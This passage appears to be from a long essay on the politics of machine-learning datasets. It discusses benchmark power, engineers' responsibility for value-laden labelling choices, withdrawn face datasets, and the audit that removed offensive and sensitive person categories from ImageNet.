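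The makers of a popular benchmark have a good deal of power over other researchers because they choose the problem those researchers try to solve. *Datasets* says that this influence may be growing, and cites a 2021 study in which Bernard Koch and colleagues found that researchers were concentrating on fewer datasets. Hardt grants most of the critics' case, including the claim that benchmarks give big technology companies an advantage. But he argues that benchmarks have still driven real progress, and that we should find out why.

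The critics seem right that choosing a benchmark can be political even if the benchmark measures accurately.

### If everything is political

The critics' argument, like Lasswell's definition of politics, makes nearly everything political. Telescopes, textbooks and grants also influence what astronomers study and who gets the good jobs. If all of these are political, the word doesn't distinguish a dataset of handwritten digits from one used to decide who gets hired.

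One answer is that if all datasets are political to some degree, the useful question is how political each one is. Similarly, a ship's crew needs to know which objects on board are heavy, even though all of them weigh something.

None of the authors discussed so far offers a scale for this. The following four questions are a suggestion for one:

- **Does the dataset sort people?** A label that divides applicants into good and bad hires affects them more directly than a label that divides irises into species.
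- **Would another reasonable choice shift an advantage from one group to another?** The word "reasonable" matters, because correcting a plain mistake may also help some people and hurt others.
- **Would the people affected dispute the choice if they understood it?** Rejected applicants may never learn which label the firm used, so their silence doesn't show that they agree.
- **Does reuse bind other people to the choice?** A choice matters more if others can't easily avoid it, because everyone uses the dataset or because nobody can collect the data again.

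These questions shouldn't have equal weight. If no reasonable alternative would change who has an advantage, the dataset's popularity and whether it includes people matter much less. The answers can also change when someone uses the dataset for a new purpose, as happened with the Enron emails.

| Dataset | Sorts people? | Would another choice shift an advantage? | Would people dispute it? | Does reuse bind others? |
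|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | No | Slightly | Hardly | Somewhat, as a benchmark |
| Protein structures | No | Possibly | Rarely | Somewhat |
| Weather records | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, for past weather |
| Skin-disease images | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, if clinics rely on them |

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, comes close to being purely technical. The people who wrote the digits were all in the United States, so a program trained on them may have trouble with the barred sevens that many Europeans write. A European bank could fix this by collecting some local handwriting, and few customers would object. The benchmark had some influence on which methods researchers pursued, but it has little now because current programs get almost every digit right.

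Protein structures are a similar case. About every two years since 1994, researchers have entered a contest called CASP, in which they predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. People may disagree about which proteins scientists should study first, since the choice could help patients with one disease before patients with another. But a patient who objects to the order has no reason to want a different answer about where the atoms are. The politics of what to measure is therefore unusually easy to separate from the measurement itself.

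This is harder to do with weather records. A gauge reading of 12 millimetres of rain is right or wrong regardless of who profits from it. But suppose a weather service can afford ten new gauges and puts them near airports, where staff can look after them. Farmers in the hills may then get worse forecasts than if the gauges had gone there, and they could fairly complain. The gap in the records would also be permanent, because nobody can go back and measure the rain that fell on a hillside in 1995, whereas more handwriting can still be collected.

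Skin-disease images are the most political of the four, because the labels are about patients and may affect who gets treatment. Even so, patients and doctors all want the diagnoses to be right, so it may seem that accuracy is the only thing to argue about. An invented example shows why it isn't. A benchmark has 1,000 images, 900 of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and two models get these shares right:

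| | Light skin | Dark skin | Overall score (900 light, 100 dark) | Overall score (500 of each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 60% | 88.8% | 76% |
| Model B | 88% | 85% | 87.7% | 86.5% |

Model A wins on the original benchmark, and model B wins if the benchmark has equal numbers from each group. Either mixture is defensible, since the first might match the patients a particular clinic sees and the second gives both groups the same weight. Even if every label is correct, the ranking can depend on whose errors count for more. Real benchmarks can be this uneven. *Datasets* mentions two face collections in which the great majority of people had lighter skin.

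An engineer can do a lot about this without settling any dispute. She can collect more images of dark skin and publish the accuracy for each group separately, so that nobody assumes the overall score applies to both. A clinic might even use model A for patients with light skin and model B for patients with dark skin, so that each group gets the better result. But if the clinic can use only one model, someone has to decide whether 4 extra points for one group are worth 25 fewer for the other, and they can't settle that by measuring the models further.

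## Whether engineers can leave the politics to others

A clinic that can use only one model for skin disease has to decide for which patients errors matter more. The engineer who tested the models could reasonably say that this decision is the clinic's, and that her job is to report the accuracy for each group and install whichever model the clinic picks. If she is right, a dataset can raise political questions while her work on it stays purely technical. Hutchinson and colleagues call this separation a myth. Whether it is one depends on who actually makes the decisions and on what an engineer owes people who are not her clients.

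### A boss, or at least a client

In *Why we need a philosophy of engineering*, Goldman (2004) argues that engineers, unlike physicists, can't find their problems in nature. In principle only one theory of the atomic nucleus is correct, whatever anyone wants to do with it. But there are many good ways to design a car, and the choice depends on how much weight to give price, size, reliability and the date it has to go on sale. Somebody has to set these requirements, based on the economic, social or political results they expect.

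Goldman says that such value judgements are "external to the technical expertise engineers command" and often seem arbitrary to the engineers themselves, so he thinks engineers need "a boss, or at least a client" to work as engineers at all. The analyst at the hiring firm is in this position. She can't determine from statistics whether a good hire is someone who stays or someone who sells, so she can't begin until somebody decides.

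If this is right, every engineering problem contains a value judgement. But an engineer can also use the argument as an excuse. If the judgement lies outside her expertise and the client makes it, she can say that the politics belongs to the client and that everything she does afterwards is technical. Goldman doesn't rule this out. He observes that engineers usually work for managers who have already committed to a course of action and hire engineers to make it possible.

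The excuse works only if the client has made the judgement, but people who build datasets often have to make it themselves. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed tried out targets on their own and dropped the ones that were hard to predict. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who had made machine-learning datasets. One had worked on IKEA Assembly, a dataset of people putting furniture together. The team wanted a balance of men and women. But it was short of time and money and didn't want to throw away recordings, so the dataset ended up with too many men, with no sign that anyone had asked for that.

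An engineer could send political questions back to the client, but building a dataset involves too many small decisions for her to send them all back. To know which ones the client ought to see, she has to recognise which affect people's interests, and she can't do that by looking at accuracy alone.

### Green's three replies

Green wrote part of his essay as a dialogue with a well-meaning sceptic, who makes the three arguments Green has most often heard from data scientists.

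Green uses a story from the historian Peter Norton to answer the argument "I'm just an engineer", which means that engineers build tools and other people decide what to do with them. In the 1920s, cars had brought chaos to American streets, and many cities asked traffic engineers for a neutral, scientific solution. The engineers retimed the signals to let cars flow freely, assuming that efficient traffic was good for everybody. This helped turn the streets into places where pedestrians didn't belong. Any other timing would also have favoured somebody, since a signal that lets cars through makes people on foot wait.

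This is a good reply to an engineer who denies that her choices have such effects, but a weaker one to an engineer who admits they do and says the city should have told her how to weigh drivers against pedestrians.

She might say instead, "Our job isn't to take political stances", and try to be as neutral as she can. Green objects that neutrality is impossible, because people's backgrounds and interests influence what they study. Scientists in a desert might learn a lot about how water evaporates and very little about ice, even if they follow every rule of scientific objectivity. He also objects that trying to be neutral is "fundamentally conservative", by which he means that it keeps things as they are.

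Green's main example is predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crimes to predict future ones. Developers who accept the usual idea of crime will direct the police towards burglars and not towards employers who withhold wages. Green cites research finding that employers steal far more through wage theft than all other thieves combined. But the police rarely enforce the laws against wage theft, so it doesn't come up when people discuss what the software should predict.

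The third argument is "We should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good". Green thinks it is the most sophisticated of the three, because the people who make it accept that the tools are political and claim only that a modest improvement is better than none. He replies that people who do "data science for social good" have rarely said what they mean by good. Some projects with that label try to make the police more accountable, while others help the police classify crimes as gang-related.

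He also argues that a small improvement can get in the way of a larger one. He compares data scientists to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step that helps most at that moment. In the same way, a hiker who always walks uphill may end up on top of a small hill next to a mountain.

His example is bail in the United States. Many defendants have to pay to stay out of jail until trial, which is hard on the poor. Some reformers wanted to replace the payment with software that predicts who will miss the trial or be rearrested before it. Others wanted to stop jailing people before trial. The software would make it easier to choose whom to detain, but using it assumes that courts should go on detaining people. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted such tools, said that the tools could no longer be part of its solution.

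The comparison with a greedy algorithm leaves out the harm of waiting. A defendant who might have gone home under an imperfect reform stays in jail while people campaign for a better one. A small reform also doesn't always prevent a large one. Green accepts that modest reforms are sometimes right and asks people to compare them with the alternatives, including ones that need no software. That is sensible advice for a legislature, but it is harder to see how an engineer with a contract to build the software can follow it, except by turning the contract down.

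### Whether trying to be neutral favours the status quo

Green's second objection to neutrality doesn't follow from his first. If no choice is neutral, an engineer who tries to be neutral will favour somebody, but not necessarily whoever is already ahead. The traffic engineers Green describes thought of themselves as disinterested experts, yet they overturned the existing order on the streets. Developers who collected text from the web without thinking much about who wrote it didn't preserve the status quo either.

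In all these cases, an unexamined choice favoured whoever had commissioned the work, or whatever was cheapest and easiest to measure. Such choices often do favour the status quo. Green's conclusion is convincing for policing, because a police force is an established authority and its records show what it already does. But if the client is a company that wants to upend an industry, an engineer who asks no questions will help it do so.

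Ciston makes a similar claim about datasets, that taking "no position" on the ethical questions they raise is still taking a position. This is true in the sense that using a dataset affects the people in it in the same way whether or not the user has an opinion about it. But affecting a dispute is different from taking a side in it. A plumber who repairs a casino's pipes helps the casino, but she may not approve of gambling.

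We prefer judges who try to set their own interests aside, even though perhaps nobody can be perfectly neutral. An analyst could try in the same way, for instance by showing the firm what happens under both definitions of a good hire rather than only the one she likes. To show that she shouldn't try, Green would have to argue that trying does harm.

He does argue this, and it is probably his best point. When people believe that a system is neutral, they give its political judgements more authority than they deserve. A rejected applicant can argue with a manager who openly prefers people who stay, but may not think of arguing with a score. This is a strong reason not to claim neutrality, but it doesn't count against an analyst who tries to be fair to both groups and says openly where she had to choose.

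Even where neutrality does protect the status quo, we have to ask whether the status quo is worth protecting, since it includes both secret ballots and unfair policing. "Conservative", in Green's sense, means only that something will stay the same, so we must judge separately whether it should.

### The case for serving the client

The American civil engineer Samuel Florman defended a much more restrained view in books and essays from the 1970s onwards. He thought that every lawful business, government agency and citizens' group should be able to get engineering advice, much as people should be able to get a doctor or a lawyer. Engineers would therefore sometimes work for causes they didn't believe in, although Florman let them refuse on grounds of conscience. He wanted citizens to decide how much safety or clean air to pay for, through their legislatures, regulators and courts, because engineers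 disagree about such things as much as anyone else and are not elected. He thought engineers' main duty was to be competent and careful.

Green shares some of this worry. He warns that democracy suffers if "unelected and unaccountable technical experts" make important decisions about government out of public view. He doesn't want engineers to have more power to decide what technology is for, and he doesn't think they can solve social problems by themselves.

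Suppose the hiring firm asks for a model that predicts who will stay, but its analyst thinks employers have long treated group B unfairly, so she quietly trains the model on the sales label instead. If it predicts perfectly, five more of the 100 applicants from B get through and ten fewer from A. She may be right about what fairness requires, but nobody chose her to decide that, and neither the firm nor the ten people from A can challenge a decision they don't know she made. Florman's view explains well why this is wrong.

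Florman's view explains less well what the analyst should do if the firm never mentioned a label. The law may not settle whether a good hire is someone who stays, and the firm may not realise there is an alternative. If she uses the payroll records because they are already on her computer, she has made the decision herself, as quietly as in the first case. So to follow Florman consistently, she has to tell the firm that there is a choice and whom each option favours, rather than just wait for instructions.

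Engineers' own codes of ethics already require something similar. The sociologist Erin Cech, in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, quotes one that puts public safety, health and welfare first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers the public, the engineer must tell the client what might happen and notify "other proper authority". Under this rule, engineers report the danger and others decide what to do, which is much less than Green wants. The rule also does little for the job applicants, because an unfavourable label isn't obviously a danger to the public and nobody has to tell the applicants about it.

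### What engineering students learn to care about

An engineer can only warn a client about effects on people if she notices them. Cech used surveys of 326 engineering students at four institutions in the north-eastern United States, 55% of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try to find out whether engineering degrees make students more or less interested in such effects. The students answered three questions about how much a successful career depends on professional and ethical responsibilities, on understanding the consequences of technology, and on understanding how people use machines. A fourth measure, social consciousness, combined questions about how much they personally cared about things like improving society and helping people in need.

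The students answered when they arrived and again in their third or fourth year. Those who went into engineering jobs answered a third time, 18 months after graduating. Cech said in an interview with NSPE, an engineers' society, that all four measures fell significantly (*Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, 2014). The measures didn't recover among the graduates who became engineers.

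In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) reported averages for an earlier sample of 245 students from the same four institutions. Between the first year and the third, the importance students gave to understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55 on a five-point scale, and the importance they gave to understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94. The importance they gave to professional and ethical responsibilities fell only slightly, from 4.31 to 4.19.

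Cech attributes the decline to a "culture of disengagement". This culture includes the belief that social and political concerns are irrelevant to "real" engineering and should be left out of it. It also includes the habit of treating technical and social skills as separate and valuing the social ones less, and the belief that people succeed or fail on their own merits. An engineer who therefore blames the poor for poverty may see little reason to do anything about it.

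Cech didn't compare the engineers with students of other subjects, so we don't know how much of the decline comes from engineering courses and how much from getting older. She found that students lost less interest if they thought their programme emphasised ethics, policy and a broad education. But in the 2010 analysis, a statistical model that included this emphasis along with students' school and gender accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how their views of a successful career changed, and about 6% for social consciousness.

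The questions about careers also partly measure what students believe about employers. A student who has noticed that companies don't promote people for worrying about consequences might give a lower answer while caring as much as before. The drop in social consciousness is harder to explain this way.

Students may also have changed since the first of these surveys began in 2003. In interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large American public university, most were deeply concerned about how AI affects the public. Most also felt unprepared to deal with these effects at work, and some said their courses treated the subject as a soft skill.

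In the NSPE interview, Cech gave an example of what can happen when engineers don't think about users. A graduate student told her about software that his laboratory was designing to help autistic children recognise emotions in faces. Several high-school students who visited the laboratory couldn't get it to work. One said that it didn't work on Black people, and he was right. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to try it on anyone who wasn't. As Cech says, this was also bad engineering, because the software didn't do what it was meant to, and Florman could have agreed with her about that.

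### LeCun, Gebru and a blurred photograph

A similar failure caused a public argument in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that takes a blurred photograph and generates a sharp face that would match the photograph if blurred. Someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced an image of a white man.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that the program made everyone look white because most of the people in its training pictures were white. The same program trained on pictures from Senegal, he wrote, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, replied that she was tired of this framing. She said that people couldn't reduce the harms of machine learning to biased data, and that many scholars had already tried to explain this. LeCun also suggested that the problem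 concerned engineers more than researchers, since bias does more damage in a product than in an academic paper. The argument became heated, and LeCun soon announced that he was leaving Twitter.

LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining one program's output, and he was probably right that other training pictures would have changed it. The program's design mattered too, because many sharp faces can match the same blurred one, and showing several of them would at least have made clear that each was a guess. Gebru was talking about harm in general. For example, if a government uses a face-recognition system that works equally well on everybody to identify people at demonstrations, no improvement in the training data would resolve the demonstrators' complaint.

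LeCun's distinction between engineers and researchers has some merit. If PULSE had stayed in a laboratory, its mistake would have hurt few people. But this division of work depends on what happens to research data after its release. If the data ends up in products, an engineer may inherit a researcher's choice without knowing that anyone made it.

### Withdrawn datasets that people still use

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed 946 papers that cited three well-known datasets of pictures of people: Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark from 2007; Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M; and DukeMTMC, a set of videos that researchers had recorded on Duke's campus. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC took them down in 2019, after critics objected to how researchers had collected the pictures and how people were using them.

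People kept using the withdrawn datasets. Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. In this sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample is typical, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365. Some of these projects may have begun before the withdrawal, but starting a new one would also have been easy. Two public archives still had MS-Celeb-1M, five other datasets contained its pictures, and 20 online repositories offered models already trained on it.

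The makers hadn't clearly told anyone to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the rules on research with human subjects, but the explanation didn't appear in official channels. Someone who found a copy might not have known that anything was wrong with it.

Licences didn't confine the data to research. Microsoft licensed MS-Celeb-1M for non-commercial research only, but 18 of the 21 repositories with models trained on it had licences that permitted commercial use. It isn't clear whether dataset licences apply to models trained on the data. Peng and colleagues quote someone in an online discussion who said that nearly everyone assumes they don't, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The researchers describe their evidence about products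 as tentative and anecdotal, since companies rarely reveal what they trained a model on, but it still makes LeCun's distinction look weak.

It would be unfair to blame the original makers for everything that followed. Peng and colleagues found 41 datasets and groups of models derived from the three collections, and 21 of them enabled a new use that raised new ethical concerns. During the Covid pandemic, for example, researchers added masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that programs could learn to recognise people wearing them, a use its makers could hardly have foreseen in 2007.

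Peng and colleagues want to divide the responsibility among the people who make datasets, the people who use them, the committees that run conferences and the wider research community. Each group may wait for the others to act, so the proposal is more convincing when each has a definite job. For instance, makers could say plainly why they have withdrawn a dataset, and conferences could require authors to check that they haven't used a withdrawn dataset.

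The people pictured in image datasets can't easily protect their own interests. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023), in *From Human to Data to Dataset*, examined 125 datasets of images from public sources and concluded that it is extremely difficult for people to trace their own pictures. They imagine a photographer who puts wedding pictures on Flickr, from which researchers copy them into several datasets. One website lets people search a few such datasets by Flickr username, which might help the photographer find the pictures but probably wouldn't help a wedding guest.

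### Lawyers, users and the makers themselves

The dataset makers Orr and Crawford interviewed in 2022 mostly thought somebody else was responsible for what happened to their work, often their institution's lawyers. Lawyers told some of them to publish links to images rather than the images themselves. A Google team made C4, a filtered collection of web text, while working on a language model. One of its makers recalled that nine people worked on the project and that "none of us was the dataset person". Google's lawyers let the team publish instructions for building the collection but not the collection itself.

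Others said the responsibility lay with users. An engineer at Common Crawl told Orr and Crawford that users have to decide what the law allows in their own country, and that there is "no practical way to enforce our terms of use". This is understandable, because someone who puts a file on the internet can't supervise everyone who downloads it.

Dataset makers can disclaim responsibility for what users do, but they decided what went into the dataset. As Orr and Crawford point out, a dataset affects any model trained on it. The C4 team's method for removing pornography shows how hard it is to hand such a decision to someone else. The team filtered the data with a public list of obscene words, which they deliberately left unchanged. One of them explained that editing the list would have meant "putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad" into the dataset. But the list already reflected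 somebody's beliefs, and using it meant acting on them. The same person later called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" as a way of removing pornography.

Some makers did accept part of the responsibility. A member of the C4 team said they had ended up with something that felt "kind of bad and wrong in certain ways". The maker of a dataset of Amazon reviews said that privacy and consent were real concerns, and that his team might never have made the dataset if it had thought about them more. Orr and Crawford don't claim that their 18 interviewees are representative. Most worked at universities or nonprofits, and people in companies were reluctant to talk, so we learn least about makers in companies, who are the most likely to have a boss or a client.

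### Five documents for one dataset

Hutchinson and colleagues keep the phrase "just an engineer" but change its meaning. In their version, an engineer recognises her own and other people's roles, interests and expertise within a larger system. She can work towards a goal that somebody else has set, as Florman thought she should, but she is accountable for her part in it.

To make this practical, they propose that people who build datasets keep five documents, modelled on those software developers use. Each has a named owner. The last column of the table shows what the hiring firm might write.

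| Document | What it explains | A possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Who needs the data, what for, and whom it will affect | For ranking applicants, and not for deciding whom to dismiss |
| Design document | How the makers will meet the requirements, and which alternatives they considered | Why the firm chose staying over sales, and how this affects each group |
| Implementation diary | What the makers decided along the way, and why | How the analyst labelled people who left because of illness |
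| Testing report | Whether the data meets the requirements, and what harm it might do | 50% of group A count as good hires and 40% of group B |
| Maintenance plan | Who will correct errors and keep the data up to date | Whom a former employee can contact about a wrong record |

The design document matters most for the question of who decides. It requires the analyst to write down that there was another label, so she can't use the payroll records without anyone noticing. If a manager reads this and approves the first label, the analyst can truthfully say that the firm made the choice. So if others read the documents, they could help engineers leave political decisions to them.

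The five documents proposed by Hutchinson and colleagues don't give the applicants any say. Hutchinson and colleagues describe accountability as having three phases, in which people first provide information, then answer questions about it before some kind of forum, and finally face consequences. The documents belong to the first phase, so a firm could complete all five, keep them private and never be asked about them.

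*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), with Gebru as lead author, had already proposed a simpler document in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions for its potential users. The paper acknowledges that makers can't anticipate every use and that writing the answers takes time. It also acknowledges that to find a bias, makers may need to know people's race or gender, which they often can't learn without invading those people's privacy.

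Experience so far gives some reason to doubt that engineers can leave the politics to others. Peng and colleagues found that it is hard to trace a dataset's documentation from a paper's citation of the dataset, and that documentation can disappear. When Microsoft took down the website for MS-Celeb-1M, the licence disappeared too, including its rule against passing the data on. Honesty can also hurt a paper's chances of publication. One dataset maker told Orr and Crawford that reviewers copy the limitations that authors admit to and use them as reasons to reject the paper.

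AI may remove the objection that documentation takes too much time. But the published description of the grant dataset from Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's automated factory helped expose an error only because a separate review compared it with the code. Documentation produced this quickly may therefore help a good deal if somebody independent checks it, and otherwise do little except reassure people.

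### What would settle the question

Part of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish. They could sample commercial dataset projects, list the choices that moved an advantage from one group to another, and find out who made each choice and whether they knew of an alternative. If clients knowingly made nearly all of these choices, engineers who say that the client decides would be right about how their work is organised. The interviews with data scientists and dataset makers suggest that these engineers would often be wrong, but there are too few interviews to say how often.

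Researchers can also test whether documentation is useful. Several teams could build a dataset for the same client's brief, with only half of them keeping the five documents. If the documents matter, the two groups should choose different labels or filters, or the client should sometimes change their mind after reading about the alternatives. Researchers could also compare how quickly use of withdrawn datasets declines when the makers explain what was wrong and when they just delete the page.

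Suppose the firm reads the design document, understands that the label favours group A, and still wants to use it, without breaking any law. No experiment will settle what the analyst should do. Florman would let her build the model, or refuse if her conscience objected. Green would want her to ask what kind of hiring the model supports and whether the people it affects would choose something else. Which of them is right depends on how far we trust firms and legislatures to treat applicants fairly, and how much power we want analysts to have. Even if she leaves the choice of label to the firm, she still has to decide whether to build the model.

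## Whether sorting pictures of people is a technical task

ImageNet had 21,841 categories because its makers wanted pictures for as many English nouns as they could cover. Of these categories, 2,832 were kinds of person, including "snob", "failure" and "kleptomaniac", though the competition version had only three kinds of person. An engineer may not be able to decide by accuracy alone which of these labels belong in a dataset, or whose pictures go under them.

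### How the insults got in

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building WordNet in 1985. They grouped nouns with the same meaning, such as "dogsled" and "dog sled", defined each group, and placed specific groups under general ones, such as "coffee table" under "table". People who study a language need a record of all the words its speakers use, so an insult in WordNet is no more a fault than an insult in a dictionary. But ImageNet's makers used WordNet's nouns to label photographs, so insults that had been recorded as part of the language became descriptions of the particular people pictured.

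In 2009, ImageNet's creators tried to keep out the worst words by dropping every group of nouns that WordNet's definitions marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) concede in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that this filter missed a number of offensive terms. It could catch a word only if WordNet's editors had marked it that way.

Software then sent each noun to several search engines, in several languages, and downloaded the results. Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about one result in ten matched the noun. Workers on Mechanical Turk checked the more than 160 million candidates one category at a time, with WordNet's definition beside the pictures. A picture was included if enough workers agreed that it matched, and the software required more agreement for categories that were harder to recognize.

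The workers judged which pictures matched a category, not whether the category made sense. Yang and colleagues think people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing. With so many candidates, a few pictures could be accepted even for a category that can't be seen in a picture. The search engines also tended to return the most distinctive pictures. For "Bahamian", they mostly returned people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

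Probably nobody decided that a particular woman was a snob. A linguist recorded the word, a programmer copied the list, a search engine matched a caption, and a few workers clicked. Everyone had an ordinary reason, as with the tomato harvester. This explains the insults more than it excuses them, because one person could have read the whole list of 2,832 kinds of person in about eight hours, at ten seconds each.

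### Crawford and Paglen's three targets

The categories became widely known in September 2019 through *Excavating AI*, an essay by the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen. They argue that the automated interpretation of images is "an inherently social and political project" because images don't describe themselves. Magritte painted an apple and wrote on the canvas that it was not an apple, and the words change how we see the painting. Someone therefore has to decide what a picture means, and Crawford and Paglen think the power to decide is political.

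They apply the argument to the taxonomy (how all the categories are arranged), to the single category, and to the labelled picture. Considering these separately is useful because a dataset can be sound in one respect and bad in another.

Crawford and Paglen object to ImageNet's taxonomy because where it places a category can itself be a judgement. ImageNet divided adult bodies into male and female only, and it placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which came under "sensualist". They compare this with the Library of Congress, which used to file books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". Librarians campaigned for years before the library changed the heading in 1972. More careful cataloguing wouldn't have helped, because the books were already filed where the scheme said they should be.

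Some individual categories are moral judgments, such as "bad person". Others name something a camera can't record, such as being a debtor. ImageNet had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, although a promotion doesn't change how someone looks.

The label on a picture can be wrong even if the category is reasonable. Kleptomania is a real disorder, and psychiatrists need the word. But ImageNet included a picture of a young woman lying on a beach towel under that label, though nothing in the picture suggested that she stole things. It also had one of a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser".

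Many of these examples are bad engineering. An engineer who cares only about accuracy can reject the labels "kleptomaniac" and "debtor" because the pictures give no evidence for them. This is a small problem for Crawford and Paglen's argument, since errors that can be rejected on technical grounds don't show that the task is more than technical.

UTKFace contains more than 20,000 pictures of faces, and its makers gave each person one of five codes for race: White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". More careful annotators couldn't make these codes correct, because whether somebody belongs with the "Others" depends on where the makers drew the lines. The apartheid government of South Africa sorted people into four racial groups and reclassified many of them, some more than once. Because people's rights depended on their group, disputes over where to draw the lines were also about power.

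Crawford and Paglen claim that politics infuses every layer of any training set, which would include one of fruit pictures. They concede that "apple" might seem uncontroversial, and Magritte's painting of an apple doesn't show otherwise, because people can interpret such a picture in many ways without disagreeing about who should get what. Their argument is much more convincing for pictures of people, who can object to their labels.

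Crawford and Paglen trained a model, ImageNet Roulette, on ImageNet's person categories to show the effect of the labels, and let the public upload photographs to it. It often gave people offensive labels, which showed that a model can learn an insult as easily as any other noun. It didn't show that companies were classifying people this way, and Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that researchers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects. But the pictures and their labels had been online for ten years without the consent of the people in them.

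### What the ImageNet team took out

Two of ImageNet's original makers, Li Fei-Fei and Jia Deng, started an audit with Yang and two other colleagues in September 2018, a year before the essay appeared. In January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except the competition's 1,000 categories.

The team first asked twelve graduate students in their department, who came from four countries, to sort the 2,832 person categories. A category was "offensive" if it was an insult in any context and "sensitive" if it could offend when misapplied, as with religion or nationality. The team told the students to mark a category as one or the other if they could think of any reason to exclude it. Workers on Mechanical Turk then rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 by how easily they could picture them. "Skier" scored 4.50, "bookworm" 3.77 and "hobbyist" 1.20, and the team set the cutoff at 4.

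| Person categories | Number | Pictures | What the team proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 | Remove them |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | Advise people not to train models on them |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 | Keep them |

Fewer than 6% of the categories passed both tests. The paper describes the removal as a plan. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* later reported that the team had removed most of the person categories.

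Whether this was a technical repair or a political decision depends on the category. The case against hard-to-picture categories is technical. If nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is a philanthropist, the label can't reliably describe what the photograph shows.

Even so, the usual technical test would have missed the problem. Yang and colleagues trained a model to tell 143 of the safe categories apart. Random guessing would get about 0.7% right. The model got 63.8% right for the categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% for the others. It reached 89% for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, largely because many of the pictures showed old objects rather than people. An engineer who looked only at the scores might have kept that category. Finding the fault would have required comparing the pictures with the definition, but not taking anyone's side.

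The insulting labels are also a fairly easy case. Removing them takes a moral judgement, since we can't tell that a word is cruel by measuring the pictures. But it is hard to think of anyone with a serious interest in keeping them, so it matters little whether we call the decision political.

Most of the unsafe categories seem to have been sensitive rather than offensive. In the post announcing the audit, Yang and colleagues reported that 2,394 of the 2,832 categories were either safe or sensitive, which leaves 438 offensive ones. If so, about 1,155 of the 1,593 unsafe categories, nearly three quarters, were sensitive categories such as "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "Anglo-Saxon", which are not insults.

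The post also reported that 219 of the safe or sensitive categories scored above 4 for being easy to picture. Only 158 safe ones reached 4, so at least 61 sensitive categories were on the removal list despite being easy to picture. The team would have kept them if visibility had been the only standard. Removing them protected people whom someone might sort by religion or origin, but it also took them away from researchers who might have had a good use for them, such as studying how search engines portray different nationalities. The team was choosing between competing interests, and probably made the right choice.

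Deciding which categories were sensitive was also a choice that other people might have made differently. The instructions gave "woman" as an example of a sensitive category, because it classifies people by sex, yet "mother" stayed in. The students marked "theist" as sensitive and "vegetarian" as safe. Yang and colleagues accept that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let website users report more categories.

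The team then looked at who appeared in the pictures they had kept. In an average category, 6.2% of the annotations for skin colour were "dark", but the figure for "rapper" was 66.4%. The team proposed a tool that would remove pictures until a category was balanced. A user might want equal numbers of men and women in one case and the proportions found in a census in another. Here, at least, the engineers acknowledged that accuracy couldn't settle the choice, and they left it to the user.

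To prepare this tool, the researchers had to pay workers to judge the gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 pictures, so correcting one way of sorting people required another. They decided not to publish these labels because a wrong one could distress the person in the picture. Crawford and Paglen object to a more extreme case, in which IBM took nearly a million pictures from Flickr to make face recognition fairer and recorded features such as facial symmetry and skull shape.

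### When the makers withdraw the whole dataset

Tiny Images, like ImageNet, took its categories from WordNet. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) recount in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* that Prabhu and Birhane extended Crawford and Paglen's analysis in 2020 and found slurs and other offensive labels in Tiny Images. The collection has since gone offline.

Withdrawing everything avoids having to decide whether "vegetarian" is more acceptable than "theist". But it ends the harmless uses, and copies can survive, as happened with the withdrawn face datasets. Crawford and Paglen also worry that if a model has learned from a dataset that is no longer available, outsiders can't examine the labels to find out why the model behaves as it does. The people in the pictures have an interest in having them removed, but people whom the model classifies may benefit if someone keeps a copy. An archive that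 admits only approved researchers might serve both groups, though somebody would have to pay for it and decide whom to admit.

### Lyons and the photographs of ten women

Before turning to ImageNet, Crawford and Paglen examined JAFFE, a much smaller dataset of photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions. They wrote that it was meant to help machines recognise emotions. They also listed assumptions they found in it, such as that there are six emotions plus a neutral state, and that a person's expression has a fixed relationship to what she feels.

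Lyons (2020), one of JAFFE's three makers, replied in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*. He and his colleagues took the photographs in 1996 to test a model of how people perceive facial expressions. In their first article about the images, they did not train a learning algorithm or report recognition rates. JAFFE became a training set later, after a computer-vision researcher heard Lyons give a talk and proposed working together.

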